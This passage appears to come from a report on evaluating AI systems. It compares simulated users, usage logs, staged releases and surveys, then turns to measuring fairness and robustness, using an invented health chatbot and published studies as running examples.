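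Liu and colleagues therefore compared whole collections of conversations. They took 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, summarised what each user wanted, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. The simulated users generally wrote more, revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot much more. Some of the difference may come from the chatbots, since the real users had talked to older ones.

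Simulated users can raise a system's score by being easier to serve than real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this with τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves airline and retail customers. They had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

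Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling the simulator to be ruder and vaguer, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits moved closer to those of people, but the simulator's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. A lower success rate for the agent doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. The agent did worse with four specially trained simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions.

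### Why matching averages are not enough

The table shows three sets of users from Liu and colleagues' study. All three sent the same average number of messages per conversation.

| | Real users | GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | GPT-5.2, detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per conversation | 7.01 | 7.01 | 7.01 |
| Words per conversation | 150 | 418 | 2,102 |
| Rate of language errors | 9.17 | 2.06 | 6.52 |

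The match in the first row is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers limited the simulated conversations to between four and ten turns. The other rows show that a simulator can match people on one measure while differing greatly on others.

An average also hides variation on the measure it summarises. Suppose every simulated patient sends seven messages, while half of real patients give up after two and the other half send twelve, which also averages seven. If the chatbot asks the decisive question after the fifth message, all the simulated patients will answer it, but half of the real ones will already have left. A developer who looked only at averages would miss that the question comes too late for people who are tired or impatient.

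Success rates can mislead in the same way. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of success with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulated user, and it was 45.2% with participants in the United States. But the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The average gap across the six levels was 15.1 points. Chance probably explains part of this gap, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each, and the agent may have failed some tasks all five times by bad luck.

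The causes of failure also differed, although simulated and real conversations were similar in length. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. Some of the human mistakes may be artefacts of the study, since participants followed written instructions about an imaginary order, whereas real customers know what they bought. Still, a developer who saw only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's errors and pay too little attention to misunderstandings.

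The simulator also represented some groups worse than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English, and the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the average gap was 20.3 points. A test that used only this simulator would have missed this fairness problem and would have been less accurate for the group the agent served worse.

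Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that each simulated conversation has to be usable on its own. A simulator could convey the whole request in half of its conversations and sound human in the other half, and its averages would look reasonable even though no conversation did both. They count a conversation as valid if it avoids basic faults such as copying out the instructions, ends properly and conveys at least 80% of the request, and if at least one of three automatic detectors classifies its messages as written by a person.

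By this standard, 6.7% of conversations by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best instructed assistant, were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier trained simulator. The rate was 46.2% for the team's own model, UserLM-2.0, and 80.2% for real conversations. For requests with seven parts, UserLM-2.0's rate was 13%, against 82% for real conversations. The standard is lenient, because a conversation has to pass as real with only one detector. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average probability of 9% of being real.

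### When simulated data can support claims about people

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) ask what would justify using simulated participants as evidence about human behaviour. They discuss behavioural experiments and surveys, but their argument also applies to tests of chatbots. They criticise the common practice of showing that simulated and human results agree in one setting, then relying on simulation alone in a related one.

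This approach is safe only under two conditions. First, the model's training data must not include the test scenarios or others of the same kind, because success on familiar scenarios is little evidence of success on new ones. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually can't check this directly. Second, replacing people with the model must leave the quantity under study unchanged, and small errors don't guarantee this. Suppose a simulator overstates novices' success with a chatbot by 5 points and understates experts' success by 5 points. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is exactly right, but the estimated gap between experts and novices is 10 points too small.

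Accurate labels don't guarantee an accurate analysis. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet an analysis based on its labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They also cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulator that nearly always finds an effect will confirm most real ones, so agreement with positive results is weak evidence that it simulates people well.

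The paper's preferred method for firm conclusions is statistical calibration, which combines simulated participants with a sample of real ones. In one version, researchers test some people, simulate the same people, and then simulate many more from the same population:

estimate = result for people + λ × (result for the extra simulated people − result for the simulated copies)

Suppose 40% of 200 real patients choose the right level of care, compared with 55% of their simulated copies and 52% of 5,000 extra simulated patients. With λ = 1, the estimate is 40 + 1 × (52 − 55) = 37%. The simulator greatly overestimates how often patients choose correctly, but this error affects both simulated groups and cancels out. The remaining difference suggests that the 200 patients were slightly more capable than average. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ approaches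 zero if the simulator's predictions are not useful.

The gains in precision so far are small. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions, which is equivalent to a sample about 13% larger. In the 110-person trial discussed earlier, the same increase would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 26 percentage points to about 24.5. Researchers also need human participants to measure the simulator's bias, and they may need so many that they could run the study without the simulator.

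Hullman and colleagues are more open to simulation in exploratory work, provided that people take part in the final test. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents in pilot studies, where they could reveal badly designed tasks before researchers pay anyone to attempt them. Simulation can also find dangerous faults. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient to ignore chest pain, then it can give that advice, even if the simulated patient is unrealistic. But the test doesn't measure how often the chatbot would do so with real patients, and finding no faults with simulated patients doesn't show that it is safe.

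### Logs, telemetry and incident reports

Usage logs and telemetry record real use, so nobody has to act out a role. Logs store what people typed and what the system replied. Telemetry automatically measures what people do in software, such as how long a programmer takes to approve a colleague's code.

Gul and colleagues trained and checked their simulator using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They filtered about 3.2 million conversations down to 199,249, in part by removing every conversation with only one user message. They examined a test set of 2,000 requests in detail. In conversations of up to six turns, people conveyed 56% of their request in the first message, while two assistants instructed to play users conveyed 70% to 77%. A third of the real users' messages only repeated information they had already given.

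This is useful evidence about how people make requests, which few would remember accurately if asked. But the filtering left about 6% of the original conversations, and the test set deliberately included equal numbers of simple and complicated requests. The figures therefore don't describe a typical WildChat user, let alone a typical patient. They also don't explain the repetition, which could come from a forgetful user or from a chatbot that ignored the first message.

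Selection effects also make trends harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues cite an index in which Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude, classified 52% of tasks in its logs as assisting people, up from 47% in 2025. People may have changed how they work, but new customers with different jobs could produce the same rise. Users also choose tasks they think the AI can handle, so a high success rate in logs is weak evidence of how well it would do on the tasks they don't give it.

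Researchers usually use an AI model to label large logs, and the model's mistakes become part of the results. Liu and colleagues checked their model's labels for what users wanted against 90 conversations labelled by hand, and found that about a quarter of the model's labels were wrong.

Records of real use often omit the outcome that matters most. A health chatbot's log may end with advice to go to hospital, without showing whether the patient went. Even in the large trial with Fitbit users, the researchers could check the chatbot's accuracy for only a small fraction of participants.

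Users may disagree with an automatic record of the outcome. In τ-bench, a program compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the correct one. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations to be successes, and 33% of the official successes to be failures or only partial successes. The researchers conclude that the automatic score misses much of what matters to customers. They are partly right, because requiring an exact match rules out equally good solutions. But customers can't see the database, so some may have believed in a refund that the agent never made. Earlier audits had also found errors in the test's answer key. An evaluator needs both measures and should investigate the cases where they conflict.

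Workplace telemetry can reveal extra work that individual users don't notice. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, compares field experiments in which developers completed 26% more tasks per week with team telemetry in which code-review time rose by 441%. For example, if a change used to take ten hours to write and one to review, halving the writing time while review time rose by 441% would cut the total only from 11 hours to 10.4. The programmer could truthfully report saving five hours, while a colleague would spend over four more hours reviewing. The paper also finds that self-reports tend to diverge from independent measurements.

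Incident reports, in which users or staff describe something that went wrong, can alert evaluators to faults that nobody thought to test for. They don't show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many conversations went well. Michels and colleagues note that their own collection of failures shows that such failures happen but not how often, because they stopped adding cases once a pattern was clear. More reports don't necessarily mean more faults. Daniel Stenberg, who created the software tool curl, stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws in it after a flood of worthless AI-generated reports.

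Collecting logs puts privacy at risk, and privacy is one of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, families and employers, and removing names may not be enough if a rare disease and a small town identify the patient. Removing the disease as well would make the log useless for checking medical advice. The risk remains if developers train simulators on the logs, because a model may repeat private information from its training data, as Gul and colleagues warn. Evaluators can reduce the harm by asking for consent, keeping only what they need and letting only a few approved researchers work with the full text. But people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, so asking for consent can make selection effects worse.

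### Staged releases as natural experiments

Logs alone can't show what would have happened without the AI. A staged release can help, because people who already have the system can be compared with those still waiting for it. A natural experiment can also help, because circumstances outside the researchers' control create groups comparable enough to estimate an effect. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considers staged releases underused, and notes that companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once anyway.

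Suppose a health service has enough server capacity to offer a chatbot in 20 towns in March and in another 20 in June. It records the percentage of patients who choose the right level of care.

| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with the chatbot from March | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Towns still waiting | 43 | 47 | +4 |

Comparing the April figures gives the chatbot credit for 3 points, but the towns that received it had started 3 points behind. Looking only at those towns gives 10 points, but care also improved where there was no chatbot, perhaps because of a public information campaign. The usual estimate subtracts one change from the other:

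effect = change with the AI − change without it = 10 − 4 = 6 points

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups of towns would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier months. The June release provides another check, because the waiting towns should then improve too.

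The reason for the rollout order matters most. An order based on server capacity or geography may have little to do with how capable patients are. If the health service starts with the towns whose doctors are keenest, or lets patients sign up for early access, the estimate mixes the chatbot's effect with the doctors' or patients' enthusiasm. Use of other chatbots in the waiting towns and similarities between people in the same town cause the same problems as in a trial.

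If the order of the staged release is arbitrary anyway, the health service could draw lots to decide it. That would turn the release into a randomised trial at almost no extra cost, and nobody would have to wait more than three months for the chatbot.

### What self-reports can establish

A survey is often the only way to find out what people think an AI has done for them. In a survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, METR tried to make such answers more dependable by asking about the value of AI in three ways. For example, respondents estimated how long their previous month's work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need as replacements.

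The answers were moderately correlated, which suggests that most people weren't guessing at random. But two questions that METR had designed to give equivalent answers produced noticeably different ones. Even consistent answers could be inaccurate, because someone who overestimates the benefit of AI will probably do so however the question is worded.

Asked in the same wording about each year, the median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. This is good evidence that these respondents believe the benefit is growing, but weaker evidence of actual growth, because they estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their predictions match their later impressions.

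METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary. This answer seems to support the claim of large benefits, but nobody had to pay, and METR used an AI model to estimate respondents' salaries. Employees' willingness to pay also differs from the value of their work, most of which goes to the employer.

Self-reports can show what respondents use AI for, which tools they prefer and what frustrates them, but not how much AI improves their work. The gains are especially hard to establish when, as here, the heaviest users report the largest ones, because heavy use may produce larger gains or people who expect large gains may use AI more. METR recommends also asking managers or productivity researchers, though their estimates would also need checking against measured results.

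### Cost, speed and validity

| Method | Cost and speed | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Expensive; weeks to years | The average effect of access on the people tested | The model may be out of date by publication |
| Simulated users | Cheap and fast | That a system can fail in a particular way | Simulated users are often easier than real ones |
| Logs and telemetry | Cheap once the system is in use | What users actually do | Self-selected users, missing outcomes, loss of privacy |
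| Staged release | Little more than the release itself; weeks or months | The average effect in ordinary use | Early and late groups may differ |
| Survey | Fairly cheap and fast | What people believe and prefer | People misjudge the effect on themselves |

UserLM-2.0 produces 100 valid conversations for an estimated 11 cents, while GPT-5.6 Sol costs about $205 for the same number because most of its conversations are invalid. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the simulator against people, for which Zhou and colleagues needed 451 participants. About 70% of METR's respondents were paid, at an average of $200 each and roughly $49,000 in total.

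Zhou and colleagues suggest a compromise that would keep these costs down. Evaluators would compare many systems using simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area covered, and report whether the ranking stays the same. This would suit a developer choosing between ten versions of a health chatbot, but a ministry deciding whether to offer the chosen version to patients would still need a trial or a well-planned staged release.

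Trials are also likely to become more expensive. METR points out that as AI does more of a task, doing it without AI takes comparatively longer, and researchers have to pay the control group for that time.

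## Tests that turn ethical principles into measurements

Trials, simulations and logs all need a quantity to record. For the health chatbot, this can be the share of patients who choose the right level of care. The principle that the chatbot should be fair does not name a quantity, so someone has to make several decisions before a test can measure it.

### From a principle to a pass mark

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework from political science that divides measurement into four levels: everything people might mean by a concept, an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it (such as instructions for raters) and the resulting measurements. Wallach and colleagues criticise AI researchers for often going straight from the broad concept to the instruments. For example, crowdworkers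 for two widely used tests for stereotypes received only a broad definition, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

The table follows fairness from principle to pass mark in an invented test of the health chatbot.

| Step | Example | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The chatbot should treat patients fairly | Whether fairness is worth the cost of testing |
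| Construct | Groups of patients with equally urgent symptoms get equally safe advice | Whether to compare groups or individuals, and which groups |
| Indicator | Share of emergencies in which the chatbot sends the patient to hospital | Missed emergencies count, and needless trips don't |
| Test | 500 written emergencies, each in the words of a native and a non-native speaker of English | Whose way of writing to include, and which doctors define an emergency |
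| Pass mark | The lower group's rate is at least 80% of the higher group's | How much inequality to accept |

The most important choice is which construct of fairness to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people, from group fairness, which requires similar treatment of groups. A chatbot could miss one emergency in five among both men and women and still give opposite advice to two women with the same symptoms. Individual fairness would rule this out, but an evaluator would first have to define which patients are similar, and people disagree about that too.

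*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes three families that cover most definitions of group fairness. Independence would require the chatbot to send the same share of each group to hospital, which suits triage badly if one group is older and has more emergencies. Separation requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true condition. Sufficiency requires a decision, such as advice to go to hospital, to be right equally often in each group. The example in the table uses part of separation.

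A poor indicator can bring back the unfairness that the construct was meant to exclude. Jacobs and Wallach describe US models meant to select the patients with the greatest needs for extra care. Many of them predicted future costs instead. Black patients had often cost less than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a similar example from employment, in which an employer who measures staff quality by past salary carries existing pay gaps into the new decision.

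The pass mark of 80% comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment discrimination law. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), under this rule a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact, and fairness researchers now use the rule in many other fields. Suppose the chatbot recognises 80% of emergencies described by native speakers and 65% of those described by non-native speakers. The ratio is 81%, so it passes. But it misses 20% of native speakers' emergencies and 35% of non-native speakers', so an emergency is 75% more likely to be missed if a non-native speaker describes it. If the evaluator had compared miss rates instead, the ratio would have been 57% and the chatbot would have failed.

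Evaluators can check an indicator before relying on it, and several of the seven aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach list would suit this test. The miss rates should roughly agree with an established measure, such as doctors' reviews of real conversations. They should also predict something outside the test, such as how often patients from each group arrive at hospital too late. Finally, the evaluator should consider how people will behave once the measure matters, since a developer could pass this test by having the system send everyone to hospital.

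### What existing measures cover

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) examined how computing researchers have made these choices. They searched two large collections of computing papers from January 2017 to August 2023, then added papers from reference lists and expert recommendations. Four researchers screened the results and kept 257 papers, which proposed 791 measures for 11 ethical principles.

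For each measure, the team recorded which part of the system it examines, which attribute it quantifies, which hazard it could reveal and what harm might follow. For example, a bank might compare how often its model approves loans for men and for women. The part examined is the model's output, the attribute is the distribution of approvals, the hazard is an unequal distribution, and the harm is that some people can't get a loan.

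| Principle | Measures | What most of them examine |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 (46%) | The model or its output |
| Transparency | 167 (21%) | The model or its output |
| Privacy | 112 (14%) | Data and inputs |
| Trust | 84 (11%) | The user's interaction with the output |
| Seven other principles combined | 79 (10%) | The user's interaction with the output |

Some measures count towards more than one principle. The seven neglected principles are freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility. Of all measures, 57% examined the model, 43% its output, 25% the user's interaction with the output and 16% the data. Even fewer examined a whole system, and most of those concerned energy use or emissions.

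This matters for the chatbot because the way its parts interact can cause harm even when each part passes its own test. The model may give good advice that the app shortens badly, or that patients misread. Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. Only 213 measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for judging the result, and few papers discussed what the threshold should be. Apart from some work on energy and emissions, the papers also measured systems at only one point in time, although harm often builds up gradually.

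The review gives every proposed measure the same weight, however widely it is used. It covers only computing literature collected up to February 2024, before much of the research on today's chatbots. Technical robustness was not among the 11 principles, so the counts don't show how often researchers check whether a fair result remains fair when conditions change.

### Robustness by group

Tests of robustness are better established. Evaluators change an input without changing its meaning, try the system on data unlike its training data, or attack it by searching for the change that does the most damage. A strict score is:

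robust accuracy = share of cases the system gets right under every permitted change

If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 cases right as written, but only 70 of them right in all five rewordings, its accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 70%. Robust accuracy depends on which changes the evaluator permits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system may withstand small changes and fail under larger ones, so the limit on their size has to be realistic. Testers can cap how far each pixel in an image may change, but text has no such natural limit, because deleting the word "no" is a tiny change that can reverse the meaning.

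The choice of changes also determines whose messages are tested. For *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) designed nine changes to patients' messages with vulnerable groups in mind. Typos and extra spaces represented the writing of patients with limited English or little experience with technology, and hesitant language represented that of patients with health anxiety. Across four models, the changes shifted advice about managing at home by an average of 7% to 9%. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the models were more likely to tell women to stay at home even after the researchers had removed all references to gender.

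The follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians. On the original messages, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict in 91.7% of decisions, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the researchers made the messages more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never lost more than 3.6 points, but it started with the lowest accuracy. A chatbot that gave everyone the same advice would show no drop, so a small drop is reassuring only if accuracy remains high.

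Rewriting a message may accidentally change its medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. Leaving out the cases where the physicians' verdict changed favours them, but it doesn't explain why the models did worse.

Altered messages made models more likely to tell patients to stay at home in the first study, but more likely to recommend unnecessary care in the second. The studies used different models and mostly different cases, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but a ministry can't assume that an unstable chatbot will err towards caution.

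An overall score can also hide which users are most affected by errors, as it did with the confident and hesitant writers. If robust accuracy is 80% for nine-tenths of users and 50% for the rest, the average is 77%. An update that raises the first figure to 84% and lowers the second to 40% would increase the average to 79.6%, so the developer could report an improvement even though the chatbot had become worse for the users it already served badly.

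The smaller group's figure is also less certain. In a random sample of 1,000 users, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for the larger group and 10 for the smaller one. Testing 500 people from each group would reduce the smaller group's margin to about 4 points. If an overall figure is needed, the evaluator could then weight the results by the groups' real sizes. But this works only for groups that someone has thought to compare. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, and a system can be fair on each characteristic separately but unfair to people with a particular combination.

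Gaps between groups persist in recent models. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) posed the same mathematics, algorithm, logic and planning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. All the model families did worse in African American Vernacular English, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To test whether the gap came from how models split words into pieces, Yang made nine smaller models read one character at a time. The gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four, so the cause must lie at least partly in what the models learned.

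De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* that most tests of dialect use artificial or isolated text. They used 100 excerpts from real conversations instead. Of three model configurations, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best at recognising features of African American English but used the fewest of them when it continued the conversation, so its rank would reverse depending on whether the test measured recognition or production. Whether a health chatbot should imitate a patient's dialect at all is also a question of values, since some patients might find this patronising.

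Resistance to misuse can also differ between groups. In *LSR* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The test used only 14 requests per language, so the order of the four West African languages is uncertain, but the difference between English and Igala is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some apparent unfairness is instability, where a model judges identical inputs differently. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) separates the two in models that grade call-centre staff. Changing details that should not affect the grade reversed a similar share of judgements by Claude 3.5 Haiku (10.57%) and DeepSeek-R1 (10.88%). But when the researchers repeated identical inputs, Claude never changed its judgement, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 9% of the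 time. Nearly all of Claude's reversals therefore look like bias, while most of DeepSeek-R1's could be random.

### When one property costs another

Making a system more robust can make it less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, was an early statement of this conflict. In an invented example, a model that considers only the symptoms in a patient's message is right in 85% of cases. It could reach 92% by also considering the message's length, because people in serious trouble tend to write less. If it ignores length, a long message from a patient having a heart attack can't mislead it, but its accuracy stays at 85%.

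Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* that the conflict persists in models that combine images and text, but that part of it comes from the method of defence. Developers usually defend such models by training them on attacked images, which lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Nie and colleagues replaced the parts of CLIP, a widely used model, one by one with those of a defended version. In one test, replacing only the layer that first processes the image raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%, and replacing part of the next layer as well raised it to 80.7%. Changes deeper in the network added little protection and harmed performance on unfamiliar images.

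Adapting only the earliest layers improved accuracy by 10.8% on ordinary images and by 4.4% on attacked ones compared with a standard defence, averaged over 16 benchmarks. Because the comparison is with another defended model, it doesn't prove that a model can be defended without losing performance. But *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that image models trained against attacks on a very large scale kept strong general performance.

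Protection against one kind of change may not help with another. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), a version of CLIP hardened against attacks was less robust than the ordinary version on naturally difficult images. Other hardened models often did worse on standard benchmarks as well. A claim that a system is robust is therefore incomplete unless it names the changes tested. None of these experiments measured the trade-off in a leading commercial chatbot, so it is unknown whether it persists there.

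A model can become much fairer with little loss of accuracy. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia-6.9b, an older research model, as it learned to associate occupations with men or women. Stopping its training early would have improved fairness by 92.5% on the team's measure and reduced accuracy on a language test by 1.7%. The model also made more assumptions about gender than a much smaller one, so greater capability did not make it fairer. A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describes a comparison in which models with explicit reasoning were slightly safer than others but more vulnerable to bias. Developers who measured only safety would have missed this vulnerability.

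Privacy can conflict with both accuracy and fairness. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise, and a smaller value of its parameter ε gives stronger protection. In its simplest form, it adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 / ε people to a published count, which is about 14 people when ε = 0.1. An error of 14 people changes a published rate by 0.14 percentage points among 10,000 patients, but by 14 points among 100. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in 2019 that training models with differential privacy similarly reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups.

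Even a simple fairness test requires information that many people consider private. A ministry that doesn't record patients' ethnicity can't compare error rates between ethnic groups. Jacobs and Wallach prefer to let people state such characteristics themselves, because guessing them from names or other data can cause new harm. Patients who decline to answer will be missing from the comparison.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

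Better methods may ease the conflicts above, but the conflict between fairness criteria is mathematical. It became widely known through COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As Jacobs and Wallach recount, Angwin and colleagues showed in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend, which could be true even if Angwin and colleagues were right.

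Chouldechova showed why in 2017, with an identity that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also uses:

false-positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

For the health chatbot, the base rate is the share of patients who have an emergency. Precision is the share of hospital recommendations that are right, and the miss rate is the share of emergencies for which the chatbot doesn't recommend hospital. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without an emergency that it sends to hospital.

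Suppose precision is 80% and the miss rate is 20% in two groups of 1,000 patients each, but half of group A and only a fifth of group B have an emergency.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 500 | 200 |
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 400 | 160 |
| Emergencies missed | 100 | 40 |
| All patients sent to hospital | 500 | 200 |
| Sent needlessly | 100 | 40 |
| Patients without an emergency | 500 | 800 |
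| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The chatbot recognises emergencies equally well in both groups, and its advice to go to hospital is equally reliable. But patients in group A who don't need to go are four times as likely to be sent there as those in group B. If the developer raised group B's false-positive rate to 20% without changing the number of missed emergencies, 160 people in that group would go needlessly instead of 40. Precision for group B would fall to 50%, so the advice to go to hospital would be less reliable for group B than for group A.

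A better model reduces the gap in false-positive rates but doesn't remove it. With precision of 95% and a miss rate of 5%, the false-positive rates fall to 5% and 1.25%. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3.75, but the ratio remains 4 to 1 because it depends only on the base rates. Only perfect prediction brings both rates to zero. With an imperfect model, someone has to choose which quantities should be equal, although the choice affects fewer people as the model improves.

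Equal base rates would also remove the conflict, and similar base rates make it manageable. If 45% of group B had emergencies, its false-positive rate would be 16.4%, against 20% in group A. A ministry that tolerates differences of 5 percentage points could accept this gap. When base rates differ widely, adding criteria makes the conflict worse. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a system can't have both equal selection rates and equal error rates unless base rates are equal or it decides at random. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this kind of result from particular combinations of fairness criteria to every finite checklist of them.

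Developers can equalise some error rates by using a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 made its false-positive rate equal to the first group's, at 26.9%. But people with the same estimated risk would then get different decisions depending on their group. Many would call this unfair, and it may be illegal for some decisions.

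The same work suggests matching the criterion to the decision. For screening that leads only to a further check, equal miss rates may matter most. For detention, a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, so equal false-positive rates matter more. A doctor reading a risk score needs a given score to mean the same risk for every patient. This advice is sensible but doesn't settle the chatbot's case. Equal miss rates seem natural for emergencies, but a needless trip can cost a patient a day's pay, and group A would lose that pay more often.

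The base rates may be wrong. COMPAS used arrests to represent reoffending, so heavier policing of one group would raise that group's apparent base rate. If doctors have overlooked emergencies in group B, its true base rate is higher than 20%. The identity would still hold for the recorded data, but the error rates would not describe what happened to patients.

### The dispute over measuring ethics

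The strongest argument for indicators is that nobody can check a principle without them. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations use AI. Eleven complained that assessments relied too much on good faith and assumptions, six mentioned a lack of systematic tests for bias, and six described fairness as measurable on a scale. The researchers found participants through their own networks and interviewed no machine-learning engineers, so the numbers don't represent the industry. The complaints still show why voluntary principles have attracted accusations of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to avoid real constraints.

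Critics argue that indicators replace the deliberation they are supposed to inform. Jacobs and Wallach make much of the same argument, although they favour careful measurement. The usual comparisons between groups leave out questions of justice, such as whether a procedure was fair or whether a past wrong needs correcting. Mathematical language also makes a dispute about values harder to follow for the people with most at stake. Once a system is labelled "fair", an organisation may adopt it without further scrutiny.

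In their example, US school districts measured teachers' effectiveness by changes in pupils' test scores. One experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, an implausible change in ability. Some teachers lost their jobs because of low scores, in one case despite excellent reviews from the head teacher, colleagues and parents. Others began to teach to the test.

Wallach and colleagues reply that such failures call for more explicit measurement. If evaluators write down their definition before they build the test, people without technical training can challenge it. Their example is a measure of text that demeans social groups. Members of those groups might notice that the definition omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which would be much harder to notice in finished software. Wallach and colleagues also advise evaluators to examine the consequences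 of measuring. For example, a filter based on the measure might suppress text when members of these groups ask for help writing about their own lives.

This answers the complaint about mathematics well, but the complaint about power only partly. Consulting patients takes time, and the framework doesn't require developers to change the definition when patients object. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that better measurements won't necessarily lead to better systems.

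Some principles are also harder to measure than others. Rismani and colleagues found that all the measures of dignity concerned the user's interaction with the output. One was a questionnaire about whether people felt a system treated them as less than fully human. Such answers are useful, but a patient who receives polite but dangerous advice may still report feeling respected. Interviews and a working complaints procedure would reveal problems that a questionnaire misses.

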